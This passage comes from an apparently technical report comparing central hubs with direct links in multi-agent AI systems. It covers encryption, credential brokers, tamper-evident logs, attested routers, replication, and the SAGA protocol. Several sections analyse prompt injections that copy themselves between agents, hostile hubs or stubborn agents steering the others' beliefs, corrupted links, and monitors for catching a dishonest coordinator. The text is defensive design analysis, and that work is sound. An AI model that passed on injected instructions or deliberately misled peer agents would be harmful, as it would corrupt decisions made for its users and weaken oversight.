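Signed replies would not stop a router from reading secrets in the request or from withholding a reply. The proposed list of signed items also does not include the request, so a router could alter the request and the provider would correctly sign the model's reply to the altered version. To prevent this, the provider could also sign a hash of the request it received, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the text does.

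Agents that communicate through a hub could sign their messages to one another in the same way, and they could also encrypt them. The file agent would encrypt the budget with the email agent's public key, and the hub would forward it without being able to read it. The agents would need to get each other's keys from a source other than the hub, because a malicious hub could substitute its own keys and read the messages.

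Encryption between spokes also removes many of the reasons for having a hub. The hub could still check who is writing to whom and limit the number of messages, but it couldn't screen the text for injections, enforce a rule about attachments or keep a readable log. An orchestrator couldn't combine results it couldn't read. Signing without encryption is often the better compromise, since the hub can inspect a signed message but can't change it unnoticed. Agents could encrypt only the parts the hub doesn't need to see, such as a password.

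### Credentials and logs outside the hub

A credential broker, a separate service, can hold the long-term credentials and issue temporary ones for particular tasks. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes two versions for agents that use Amazon's cloud. One gives agents fake keys, then checks each request and signs it with the real key. The other keeps short-lived credentials in memory, so they never appear in the agent's settings or files.

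A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a credential, but agents can do a lot of damage quickly. In experiments mentioned in the same digest, agents went from a leaked Amazon key to stolen data in about a minute. A thief who took a 15-minute credential at a random moment would have, on average, seven and a half minutes to use it. Restricting what a credential can be used for is therefore at least as important as limiting its lifetime. A credential that allows only one payment of £1,840 to account 2093 would be of little use to a thief.

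The broker must also apply its own rules about what to issue. If it grants whatever the hub requests, an attacker who controls the hub can keep requesting new credentials. Similarly, the program that *InferD* captured searched secret stores because a gateway with permission to read a store can pass on its contents. A broker that serves every agent also concentrates credentials in one place, although it can be much smaller and simpler than the hub.

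Logs need similar separation. One way to make changes detectable is to link each entry to the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a hash function, and each *h* is a fingerprint. If an attacker changes entry 3 of a seven-entry log, every fingerprint from *h*₃ to *h*₇ changes. An auditor who has stored the original *h*₇ on another computer will notice the mismatch. If the hub keeps the only copy, the attacker can recalculate all the fingerprints.

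This protects entries only after the hub has written them. A compromised hub can still record a false account number or leave a message out. To expose this, each agent must send the outside log its own signed record of what it sent and received. An auditor can then compare the sender's and receiver's records of each exchange. Liu and colleagues tested a log kept by the client. It took about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, so a million entries would need about 1.26 gigabytes. The log helps an investigator trace which sessions a bad router handled, but it doesn't stop the router from acting.

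### Attested hardware

An enclave is an area of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement with a hash of the exact program running there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router called AEGIS that uses both.

The operator publishes the router's source code, and each client reviews and builds the code, then stores the resulting hash. Before sending a request, a small program on the client's computer requests an attestation from the router and compares the hash in it with the stored one. If the hashes match, the program encrypts the request so that only the router's enclave can read it; otherwise it sends nothing. The code in the enclave forwards the request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply, changing neither. The operator sees how many tokens to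 bill for, but not the text.

Xie and colleagues tried the types of attack Liu and colleagues had described. All of them worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS added about six milliseconds to each request. Its message-handling code is 851 lines long, which comes much closer to Anderson's third condition than the operating system he examined. However, that code runs on top of an existing enclave toolkit.

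An attestation proves only which program is running, so the client still has to find any malicious behaviour in the published code. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the router's rules and asked two coding agents to review the code; one found eight and the other found all ten. These were known types of flaw in a small program, so the result is only weak evidence that such a review would catch a subtle backdoor.

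AEGIS also leaves the operator able to see the length and timing of messages and to block them. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and that the hardware has no side channels that leak data from the enclave. The provider keys remain outside the enclave, so malware like LiteLLM's could still steal them, even though it couldn't read the clients' requests.

A hub that screens messages would need more code inside the enclave, so clients would have more to review. AEGIS's enclave code stays small because AEGIS forwards every message without inspecting it.

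## What happens when the hub fails or is overloaded, and can it be duplicated or divided?

An honest hub can still crash, and while it is down no spoke can reach another. Suppose a task needs three spokes that fail independently and each work 99% of the time. The probability that all three are working is 0.99³, or 97.0%. If the task also needs a hub that works 99.5% of the time, the probability falls to 0.99³ × 0.995, or 96.5%.

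A second, independent hub restores almost all of the difference, provided either hub can do the job alone. Both would be down only 0.005² of the time, or 0.0025%:

| Arrangement | Hub available | Task succeeds | Failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hub | Not needed | 97.030% | 2,970 |
| One hub | 99.5% | 96.545% | 3,455 |
| Two hubs, either suffices | 99.9975% | 97.027% | 2,973 |

In this example, the spokes cause about six times as many failures as the single hub. But a hub failure stops every task at once, and a hub that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. The first row also makes direct links look slightly better than they are, because agents without a hub still need some way to find one another.

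### What the second hub has to know

The second hub can take over only if it has the first one's records. For a simple relay, a copy of the rules may be enough. A replacement orchestrator needs the conversation, the plan and the results so far. Any hub that enforces rules also needs the current permissions, the list of quarantined agents and the running totals it checks against its limits. If two active hubs each kept their own count, the payments agent in the earlier example could spend £2,000 an hour through each.

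Some conversation state works only with the copy that created it. In February 2026, LiteLLM reported failures among customers who spread their OpenAI traffic across deployments with different API keys. The replies contained encrypted reasoning tied to one organisation's key, so a conversation broke if its next request went to a deployment with another organisation's key. First requests always worked, so a quick test of each deployment would have missed the problem.

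For each pending approval, the hub has to store the exact action, the user's decision, and whether it has already acted on that decision. Suppose it crashes just after the user approves the £1,840 payment. If the second hub has no record of the decision, it asks the user again, which is only an annoyance. If it has the decision but no record that the first hub already sent the money, it may pay twice unless the bank rejects duplicate payments.

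A replacement orchestrator may also make a different plan from the same records, so copying the original plan is safer than having the replacement work it out again. If the plan changes, approval of the old one should not carry over.

Two copies are not enough to keep such records consistent, because if the connection between them fails, each may treat the other as crashed, and both may act. Raft, a widely used method for keeping copies consistent, accepts a change only when a majority of the copies has stored it. Any two majorities share at least one copy, so two groups can't accept conflicting changes. Raft needs 2*f* + 1 copies to survive *f* crashes, so it needs three to survive one. If each copy works 99.5% of the time, a majority of three is working 99.9925% of the time, slightly less than the figure for two hubs in the table.

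### Copies that fail together

The calculation also assumed that the hubs fail independently, but hubs often share software, databases or suppliers. If one hub failure in ten took down both copies, both would be down about 0.052% of the time, about 21 times the figure for independent hubs.

OpenRouter (2026), a company whose gateway connects developers to many providers' models, described two outages that began in a shared component. The gateway checks every customer's API key against a database, but a cache from an outside supplier normally answers most of these checks. On 17 February the cache dropped its connections to the database, and about 20% of requests failed. The cache began to recover 13 minutes later, but its stored entries were gone, so every request needed a database lookup. The database couldn't keep up, and 80% to 90% of requests failed for the next 25 minutes. Two days later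 the same fault caused a second outage, which lasted 35 minutes.

More copies of the gateway would have sent the same lookups to the same database. OpenRouter instead added controls on how the cache refills and planned a fallback cache. Its engineers initially blamed the first outage on a denial-of-service attack that happened at the same time. Some customers mistakenly searched their own settings for the fault because the gateway returned a "User not found" error. The two outages lasted 73 minutes altogether, so even if every request failed during them, February's availability would have been about 99.8%. The assumed 99.5% is therefore not especially optimistic for a hub.

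One LiteLLM customer lost a whole fleet of gateway copies in September 2026. The gateway keeps a record of each failed call to a model provider, and a one-line change had passed those records through a function that masks credentials. As a side effect, the record roughly doubled in size with every retry, which would turn one kilobyte into a gigabyte after 20 retries. The customer's provider kept failing while Redis, a shared data store, was unreachable, and this combination made the gateway write the enlarged records to its logs. One process grew to 61 gigabytes, and the operating system killed processes dozens of times. All the copies had the defect because they ran the same version.

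LiteLLM says that large deployments use Redis on nearly every request, so many share this dependency. In April a brief database fault had a similar effect. Gateway processes froze for 30 to 120 seconds while they tried to reconnect, and stopped answering health checks. Kubernetes, which manages the gateway copies, then killed the frozen processes, although they could have recovered once the database came back.

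A malicious update can also compromise every copy of the hub at once. LiteLLM's release pipeline published one on 21 October 2026, seven months after the compromise described earlier. Operators who update their copies on different days are more likely to notice such a release before every copy is running it.

### Two orchestrators and one hostile message

Copies of an orchestrator also share a model, so if an invoice containing malicious instructions misleads the first orchestrator, it will probably mislead the second too. The second orchestrator will see the invoice because replication copies the first one's conversation to it.

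The effect of extra orchestrators also depends on whether each can act alone. Suppose each is available 99.5% of the time, and a hostile message that reaches all of them has a 20% chance of misleading any given one:

| Arrangement | Hub available | Attack succeeds, independent mistakes | Attack succeeds, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator | 99.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Two, either may act | 99.9975% | 36% | 20% |
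| Two, both must agree | 99.0% | 4% | 20% |
| Three, a majority must agree | 99.99% | 10.4% | 20% |

If a system has two orchestrators, letting either act alone improves availability but gives an attacker two chances. Requiring both to agree makes an attack harder, but the system stops if either one fails. Requiring two of three to agree improves both availability and security over a single orchestrator, but only to the extent that the three make different mistakes.

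Developers can try to achieve this by using different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

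Buying models from different companies helps only a little. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a 5-point rise in agreement. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. These models are now old, but if the link with accuracy still holds, stronger models will agree even more often when both are wrong.

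Having one model check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a related test, MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flawed questions. Kim and colleagues' figures may therefore be somewhat too high.

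The failure rate of a vote also depends on how often two models are wrong about the same question, not just on how often they give the same answer when they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by dividing the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong.

Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions, miss 10 of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to 6 of those. They agree on 60% of their shared errors, but on the broader measure, which counts all 30 questions that at least one model missed, they agree on only 20%. A hub that acted only when both models agreed would make 6 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if it relied on one model, and would refer another 24 questions to a person. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over three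 wrong answers, it would make only about 1.3 wrong decisions. Voting therefore helps in this example, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

Results on exam questions are only indirect evidence of how models handle hostile messages. In the *OMNI-LEAK* tests, email attacks that often worked on GPT-4.1 mini never worked on Claude Sonnet 4, so models don't all have the same weaknesses. But an attacker who knows which models vote can test a message on all of them before sending it. Voting works best on specific values, such as an account number, because ordinary code can't easily tell whether two differently worded plans agree.

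### Queues at the hub

A hub can also fail by falling behind. In the standard model of a single queue, where messages arrive at random and take varying times to handle, the average time from arrival to completion is:

*T* = *s* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

Here *s* is the average handling time and *ρ* is the share of the time that the hub is busy. The table applies this to a relay that needs 0.01 seconds per message and an orchestrator that needs 5 seconds per report:

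| Hub busy | Relay | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 0.05 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 90% | 0.1 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 99% | 1 second | 500 seconds |

Raising the orchestrator's load from 90% to 99% of capacity adds 10% more work but makes the delay ten times longer. Workers that start together also tend to finish together, which makes queues worse than the formula predicts. If ten reports reached an idle orchestrator at once, it would finish the last one after 50 seconds.

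A second hub can share the load, but then it may not be able to take over if the first one fails. If two hubs are each 60% busy and one crashes, the other receives 120% of what it can handle, and its queue keeps growing. Each hub needs to stay below 50% if either is to take over all the work.

Retries add traffic when the hub is least able to handle it. If clients try each failed request three more times, a failing hub can receive up to four times its normal load. Clients should wait longer before each retry, and the hub should reject excess requests early. Stop commands and the user's approvals need a separate queue, or an overloaded hub will delay them along with other messages.

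Attackers can overload the hub on purpose. Kong and colleagues describe task flooding, in which an attacker submits many long or demanding tasks until the server runs out of memory or processing capacity. Limiting the number of messages would not stop this if a few messages could each start a large job, so the hub also needs limits on tokens or computing time.

### A full context window

An orchestrator's context window also limits how many worker reports it can hold. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the instructions and plan take up 20,000, and each report takes 4,000. The remaining 180,000 tokens fit 45 reports, so ten workers would fill the window during their fifth round. If each of the 300 subagents that Moonshot reports for its Kimi swarm sent one such report, the reports would total 1.2 million tokens.

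Costs rise before the window is full, because the model reprocesses the earlier reports at every step. Adding 45 reports of 4,000 tokens each, one at a time, means processing 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 45), or about 4.1 million tokens. Providers make this cheaper by caching text that hasn't changed since the last call.

A gateway can undo that saving without causing any errors. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM moved some of the text within requests that Claude Code sent to Amazon's model service, which stopped much of the caching. Among the customers who reported the fault, the share of text served from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so an availability figure would not have revealed the fault.

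Replacing each report with a 400-token summary would make room for 450 of them but lose detail. In the payment example, "found the invoice, £1,840 due" is an accurate summary of the email agent's report, but it omits the account number. An orchestrator that read only this summary couldn't detect the mismatch between the invoice and the supplier list. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping such a detail, the detail would remain after three successive summaries 73% of the time.

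Workers can reduce the loss by returning important values, such as the amount and account, in fixed fields alongside the summary. The hub can also store the full report for the orchestrator to look up. The system should not summarise the user's instructions, because they are short and every later decision depends on them.

### Separate hubs for separate domains

Designers can divide a hub instead of copying it. For example, each trust domain, such as a department or company, can have its own hub, so a crash mainly affects that domain.

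How well dividing the hub protects against break-ins depends on how much the domains communicate. Suppose ten agents are split into two domains of five, each with its own hub. Each hub carries messages for the 20 ordered pairs of sender and receiver within its domain, and both hubs carry messages for the 50 pairs that cross between domains. An intruder in one hub could then read the messages of 70 of the 90 pairs, which is not much better than with a single hub. If only one agent in each domain may write to its counterpart in the other, only two pairs cross, and the intruder can read the messages of 22 pairs.

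This division means there is no longer a single log. If an agent in one domain reads a confidential file and an agent in another sends an email, each hub records an ordinary action. An investigator has to combine the two logs, and if another company runs one of the hubs, it may refuse to share its log. Spending limits also apply separately in each domain unless the hubs exchange totals.

### Layered hubs

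With layered hubs, each team of agents has its own hub, which reports to a hub above it. A top hub over ten teams of ten workers would read ten reports instead of 100. This uses less of its context window, but adds another summary between the workers and the final decision. A team hub that follows a hostile message can misrepresent the work of all ten of its agents, and the top hub cannot check that work independently unless it can read the original reports.

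Layers also add components that can fail. At the availabilities used earlier, a task that needs three spokes, their team's hub and the top hub would succeed 96.1% of the time.

### SAGA: central permission, direct messages

A central authority can instead decide which agents may communicate, while the messages travel directly between them. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) is one such system. Its central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents. Users prove their identity when they join, then register each agent with a contact policy and a supply of one-time keys.

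Suppose Bob's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Alice's:

1. Bob's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact Alice's agent.
2. The Provider checks the contact policy of Alice's agent. If it allows the contact, the Provider sends Bob's agent the address and a one-time key, and deducts one from the number of keys Bob's agent may have.
3. Bob's agent checks Alice's signatures on this information, connects directly to her agent and presents the key.
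4. The two agents calculate a shared secret that the Provider doesn't know.
5. Alice's agent issues a token encrypted with that secret. It contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public key of Bob's agent.
6. Bob's agent attaches the token to each request. Alice's agent checks that the token belongs to Bob's agent, has not expired and has requests left.

Step 4 uses the Diffie-Hellman method. One agent has a secret number *x* and publishes *gˣ*, and the other has a secret *y* and publishes *gʸ*, both modulo a large prime. Each agent raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result because (*gʸ*)*ˣ* = (*gˣ*)*ʸ*. In SAGA, one of the secrets belongs to the one-time key, so each new key produces a new shared secret.

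The contact policy limits how many keys an agent can get, and the most specific matching rule applies. In one example, any calendar agent at a company may have 10 keys, but a named colleague's calendar agent may have 15. If each key leads to a token for ten requests, that colleague's agent can make at most 150 requests before the owner has to allow more.

### SAGA's cost and capacity

An agent returns to the Provider only when its token runs out. The total delay for *m* requests, with *Q* requests per token, is:

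(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈*m* ÷ *Q*⌉

The brackets mean "rounded up". If each visit adds 0.165 seconds, 100 requests cost 1.65 seconds with ten requests per token, or 16.5 seconds with one. Syros and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds for the cryptography and estimated the network delays from existing measurements. They placed the two agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider on the US west coast:

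| Task | Time without SAGA | Added by SAGA | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange a meeting | 50.8 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.3% |
| Submit expenses by email | 28.2 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.6% |
| Write a blog post | 364.9 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.05% |

These shares are small partly because the models were slow. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) repeated the meeting task with GPT-5.4 mini, which took about 9 seconds in total. SAGA accounted for 0.32 seconds of that, or 3.5%, in their more widely distributed set-up. This delay is still small for a person arranging a meeting, but it would matter more to agents that exchange many short messages with new partners.

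In a conference presentation, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) estimated that SAGA could support about 270 million agents with the register divided into seven parts. They appear to have assumed that tokens last 24 hours. With one-minute tokens and the same rate of key requests, SAGA would support fewer than 200,000 agents.

Longer-lived tokens also make a Provider outage less disruptive. If tokens lasted a day and expired at evenly spread times, a 38-minute outage like OpenRouter's would affect about 2.6% of them, compared with 63% for one-hour tokens (ignoring request limits). But a compromised agent could use a stolen day-long token for longer.

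### What the Provider can't see

The Provider controls who makes contact, but it never receives the messages, so it can't screen them, log what they contain or hold a payment for approval. If each token covers ten requests, the Provider records only one contact for every ten requests. Blocking an agent stops it from getting more keys, but a token it already holds may work until it runs out, unless the receiving agent refuses it.

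Syros and colleagues (2025) list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal, but argue that limits on interactions help contain attacks that spread between agents. These limits cap how often a hijacked agent can try to attack others, but a single permitted message can carry an injection.

A firm could recover some oversight by putting a gateway between its agents and the services they use. The gateway could hold the payments agent's request to the bank for approval, even without access to the conversation that led to the request.

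### Copies that might lie

SAGA relies on the Provider to follow its own rules. Laws and colleagues demonstrated 16 attacks by a Provider that doesn't. For example, it can tell a user that it has revoked an agent while leaving the agent active. Replicating the Provider with Raft doesn't solve this problem because Raft assumes that faulty copies stop working rather than give false answers.

A system needs at least 3*f* + 1 copies of the hub to withstand *f* dishonest ones, so it needs four to withstand one. With *n* copies, it must be able to act on *n* − *f* replies, because the dishonest copies may stay silent. But the silent copies may instead be honest and slow, in which case up to *f* of the replies received are false and as few as *n* − 2*f* are honest. The honest replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, which means *n* must be greater than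 3*f*.

These copies must also exchange many more messages to reach agreement. In Laws and colleagues' tests, the protected version handled the most common requests at roughly 1% of the rate of ordinary SAGA. It added only about 2.5 seconds to the meeting task, so the loss of capacity is probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

Extra copies of the hub don't protect secrets, since any one of them can leak its data. If each of four copies independently had a 2% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%. The copies also need different weaknesses, because voting among them doesn't help if one flaw compromises all four.

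Detecting dishonesty reduces throughput much less. Laws and colleagues built a monitor that compares incoming requests with database changes, and it kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput. In another method, users send test requests with known answers, such as an attempt at contact that the policy forbids. This method kept about 85% of the throughput when tests made up a quarter of the traffic.

If the users run *m* tests every *δ* seconds, and the Provider mishandles a share *α* of requests, the expected time to detection is:

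*δ* ÷ (1 − (1 − *α*)*ᵐ*)

Three tests every 15 seconds would take about 23 seconds to detect a Provider that mishandles 30% of requests, and about eight minutes to detect one that mishandles 1%. But a Provider that targeted one user could answer everyone else's tests correctly.

Laws and colleagues also tried dividing the Provider into parts, each responsible for different users and agents. A compromised part then exposes only its own share of the records, about a tenth if there are ten parts. The operator can give the strongest protection to the most sensitive agents. With one strongly protected part in ten, the average delay was 0.63 seconds, although agents assigned to that part would still wait about 2.5 seconds. All requests pass through a router in front of these parts, so the router is another hub that can fail.

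### Client-server and peer-to-peer risks

Kong and colleagues compare client-server systems, in which agents find one another through a central server, with peer-to-peer systems, which have no such server. They expect the server to be the most attractive target for attackers, because it holds the details of every agent.

An attacker can also abuse the server without breaking in. A fake agent can imitate the name and description of a real one. Thousands of registrations can slow searches or block new agents from joining. An agent can fill its description with keywords so that the server recommends it too often. SAGA's identity checks make mass registration harder but would not stop a verified user from writing a misleading description.

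Peer-to-peer agents have no server to flood, but they have no central place to stop a task that never ends. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a programming agent writes incorrect rules for a chess game, a checking agent rejects them, the programming agent submits similar ones, and the two continue indefinitely. A hub can end this only if it has a limit on rounds. Peers could follow the same limit, but a faulty peer might ignore it, whereas a hub can enforce it on both agents.

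Kong and colleagues also consider peer-to-peer messages more vulnerable to interception because they travel long distances. Distance probably matters less than keys, since encryption protects a message over any distance if the agents have verified each other's keys. The harder problem for peers is getting genuine keys, which SAGA solves with certificates, signatures and a central Provider.

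## Does a hub limit errors and attacks better than direct links between agents?

A hub could make a system either safer or less safe. A hub that checks messages can stop a bad one before any other agent reads it. But if the hub accepts a bad message, it may send that message to every spoke, and spokes tend to trust what the hub sends.

### One bad message among ten agents

Suppose one of *n* agents sends a false or hostile message to all the others. In a star, the hub lets it through with probability *q*, and the spokes believe whatever the hub forwards. In a mesh, every agent checks for itself, and the message misleads each one with probability *r*. The average number of misled agents is then:

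- *q*(*n* − 1) in the star
- *r*(*n* − 1) in the mesh

So the star does better on average only if the hub is better than an ordinary agent at spotting bad messages. A hub that forwards everything has *q* = 1 and blocks no bad messages, so the spokes have to rely on their own checks.

Even when the checks are equally good, the two shapes fail differently. The table assumes ten agents and a 20% chance that any one check misses the message:

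| Arrangement | Average misled, out of 9 | Chance of misleading nobody | Chance of misleading all 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, only the hub checks | 1.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Mesh, each agent checks | 1.8 | 13% | Under 0.001% |
| Star, hub and spokes check | 0.4 | 83% | Under 0.001% |
| Mesh, misled agents repeat the message | 5.8 | 13% | 22% |
| Star, hub and spokes check, misled spokes repeat the message | 1.2 | 83% | 4% |

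In the first two rows, the hub usually stops the message completely but sometimes lets it mislead every agent, while in the mesh the message nearly always misleads one or two. The mesh figures assume that agents make mistakes independently. If all ten run the same model, and a message misleads either all of them or none, the mesh also has a 20% chance that all nine are misled.

The last two rows describe a message that tells its readers to pass it on. According to Paul and Nandy, Lee and Tiwari first demonstrated in 2024 that malicious prompts can copy themselves between agents like a computer virus. In the calculation, each misled agent sends one copy to every other agent, and each copy has its own 20% chance of working. Direct links give the message many more chances, so the average more than triples. The hub keeps the average at 1.2 because a message it rejects goes no further. This assumes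 that the hub judges every copy the same way, but a language model might reject one copy and accept the next.

### A faulty spoke or a faulty hub

The calculation so far assumes an honest hub. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, compared attackers in different positions, using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions. In a simplified form, an agent's belief after each round of discussion is:

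*b* = *γs* + (1 − *γ*) × (average of its neighbours' beliefs)

Here *s* is the agent's original belief and *γ* is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1. (The full model also lets an agent give weight to its own previous belief, and more weight to some neighbours than to others.)

Suppose ten agents form either a mesh or a star with one of them at the centre. An attacker controls one agent, which always insists on a false answer. The other nine start out certain that the answer is wrong and have a stubbornness of 0.2. Their beliefs eventually settle at these levels:

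| Network | Attacker's position | Average belief in the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Hub | 80% |
| Mesh | Any agent | 31% |
| Star | Spoke | 17% |

The mesh figure is the solution to *x* = 0.8 × (1 + 8*x*) ÷ 9, since each honest agent hears from one attacker and eight other honest agents. A hostile spoke must first persuade the hub, which also hears from eight honest spokes. If the hub itself is hostile, the spokes hear only from the attacker.

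Both predictions about hubs are therefore correct, but for different attackers. If the attacker took over one of the ten agents at random, the star's average would be about 23%, better than the mesh's 31%. But attackers don't choose targets at random, and the star loses this advantage once the attacker has more than about a 22% chance of controlling the hub. Adding ten honest agents would cut the mesh's figure to 17% but wouldn't change the 80% for a hostile hub.

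Abedini and colleagues found that the model closely matched the behaviour of real language-model agents in both stars and fully connected networks. A single stubborn and persuasive agent could take over the discussion. Making the other agents more stubborn helps them resist the attacker but makes it harder for them to agree, so the researchers prefer a defence in which agents gradually trust a suspicious neighbour less. An earlier paper, *NetSafe* by Yu and colleagues (2024), studied how misinformation and harmful content affect networks of agents.

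In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of an agent's position in the network. They had agents predict from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would return to hospital, with 1,000 cases for each task. They ran each network of Qwen or Gemma models twice, the second time replacing some agents' answers with biased ones written in advance. This gave them exact control over the biased answers, which they would not have had if they had instructed an agent to be biased and let it choose its own words.

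In the star network, replacing the central agent's answer changed more later decisions than replacing a spoke's. Of the five network shapes, chains and rings had the most changed decisions, and networks with many direct links had fewer. The final decision often stayed the same despite individual changes because it combined the agents' answers.

These results measure changed decisions, which are not always errors. Some models adopted the inserted bias, some became less consistent without adopting it, and some moved away from it. The agents also had the same task and information, so any of them could have noticed a strange answer, whereas many systems use a hub because their spokes have different information.

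### Shared information and corrupted links

*MESA* measured how often an attack succeeded when it corrupted a single link between agents, across six network shapes and three kinds of work. In customer service, the average success rate was about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh. In a debate, it was about 7%.

The customer-service agents each held different facts that the decision depended on, so one corrupted link could mislead their supervisor. The debaters all had the question, and a group of programming agents all had the specification, so they could notice when a message didn't fit. A hub could let its spokes make the same check by sending each one the user's original request along with its instructions, but this would also show the request to agents that don't need it.

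A mesh is somewhat less safe than the rates for single links suggest, because it has more links to attack. Suppose the customer-service rates held for ten agents, and an intruder had the same small chance of corrupting each link. The intruder's overall chance of success would be roughly proportional to 3.2 in the chain (9 links × 0.35) and 4.5 in the mesh (45 links × 0.10). The mesh is therefore safer against an intruder who can reach only one link, but not necessarily against one who can try them all.

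### Honest mistakes in 260 configurations

Most failures in ordinary use have no attacker behind them. The largest of these comparisons, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by researchers at Google and MIT, studied the mistakes that agents make by themselves. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and prompts with five designs:

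- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate directly and reach a consensus.
- A hybrid adds some direct links to the centralised design.

The paper's most striking figures are for error amplification. Relative to a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 4.4 in the centralised design, 7.8 in the decentralised one and 17.2 with independent agents. This looks like strong evidence for a hub, but it doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The average success rates show how different the two measures are:

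| Design | Success rate | Failures, relative to a single agent | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |

The third column follows from the second. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a design that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often. In the paper, the ratio of failures is between about 1.1 and 1.3.

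Error amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Google's article about *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* describes it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which is a different quantity. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the analysis accounted for the other differences between designs (*p* = 0.66).

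The paper's counts of particular mistakes are better evidence that an orchestrator catches some errors. Agents left out information they had already established in 8.3% of cases in the centralised design, 11.2% in the decentralised one and 24.1% when they worked independently. They contradicted themselves in 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8% of cases, respectively. The centralised and decentralised designs, which both compared agents' answers, had the same rate of numerical errors, 18.3%. Checking the work therefore made a large difference to omissions and contradictions, and having a hub do the checking reduced them further by a smaller amount.

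The hybrid design had the most coordination failures. Its agents misread messages, duplicated assignments or lost track of shared information in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the centralised design and 3.2% for the decentralised one. Adding direct links to a hub therefore doesn't necessarily combine the advantages of both.

### Tasks on which coordination hurt

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change with each of three designs:

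| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial questions are easy to split among agents. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings.

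The Minecraft tasks can't be usefully divided among agents. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the diorite to the crafting grid and craft the wall. The orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

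On a sixth set of tasks, which used the command line, the centralised design lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. With each design, each model attempted only 20 of these tasks and 20 of the software tasks, so small differences on either set may be due to chance.

The paper concludes that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a useful but rough warning, since office work was above it and still improved with direct links, while command-line tasks were below it and got worse with a hub. The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of models and tasks (94%), but the most direct statistical test of it was no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) after correcting for similarity among results from the same set of tasks.

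Differences in computing effort probably don't explain why the hub did no better than direct links. The paper reports equal token budgets for all designs but different step limits, with 10 steps for a single agent, 27 for the debating agents and 45 for the centralised team, not counting the orchestrator's steps. If these limits affected the results, they favoured the hub. The centralised and decentralised designs took nearly the same number of turns, about 28 and 26, compared with 7 for a single agent.

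With newer models, too, neither design was clearly better. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 48% of the time with both designs. Gemini 3.0 Pro did better with direct links (50%, compared with 44%), and Gemini 3.0 Flash did better with a hub (48%, compared with 40%).

### A user with a harmful request

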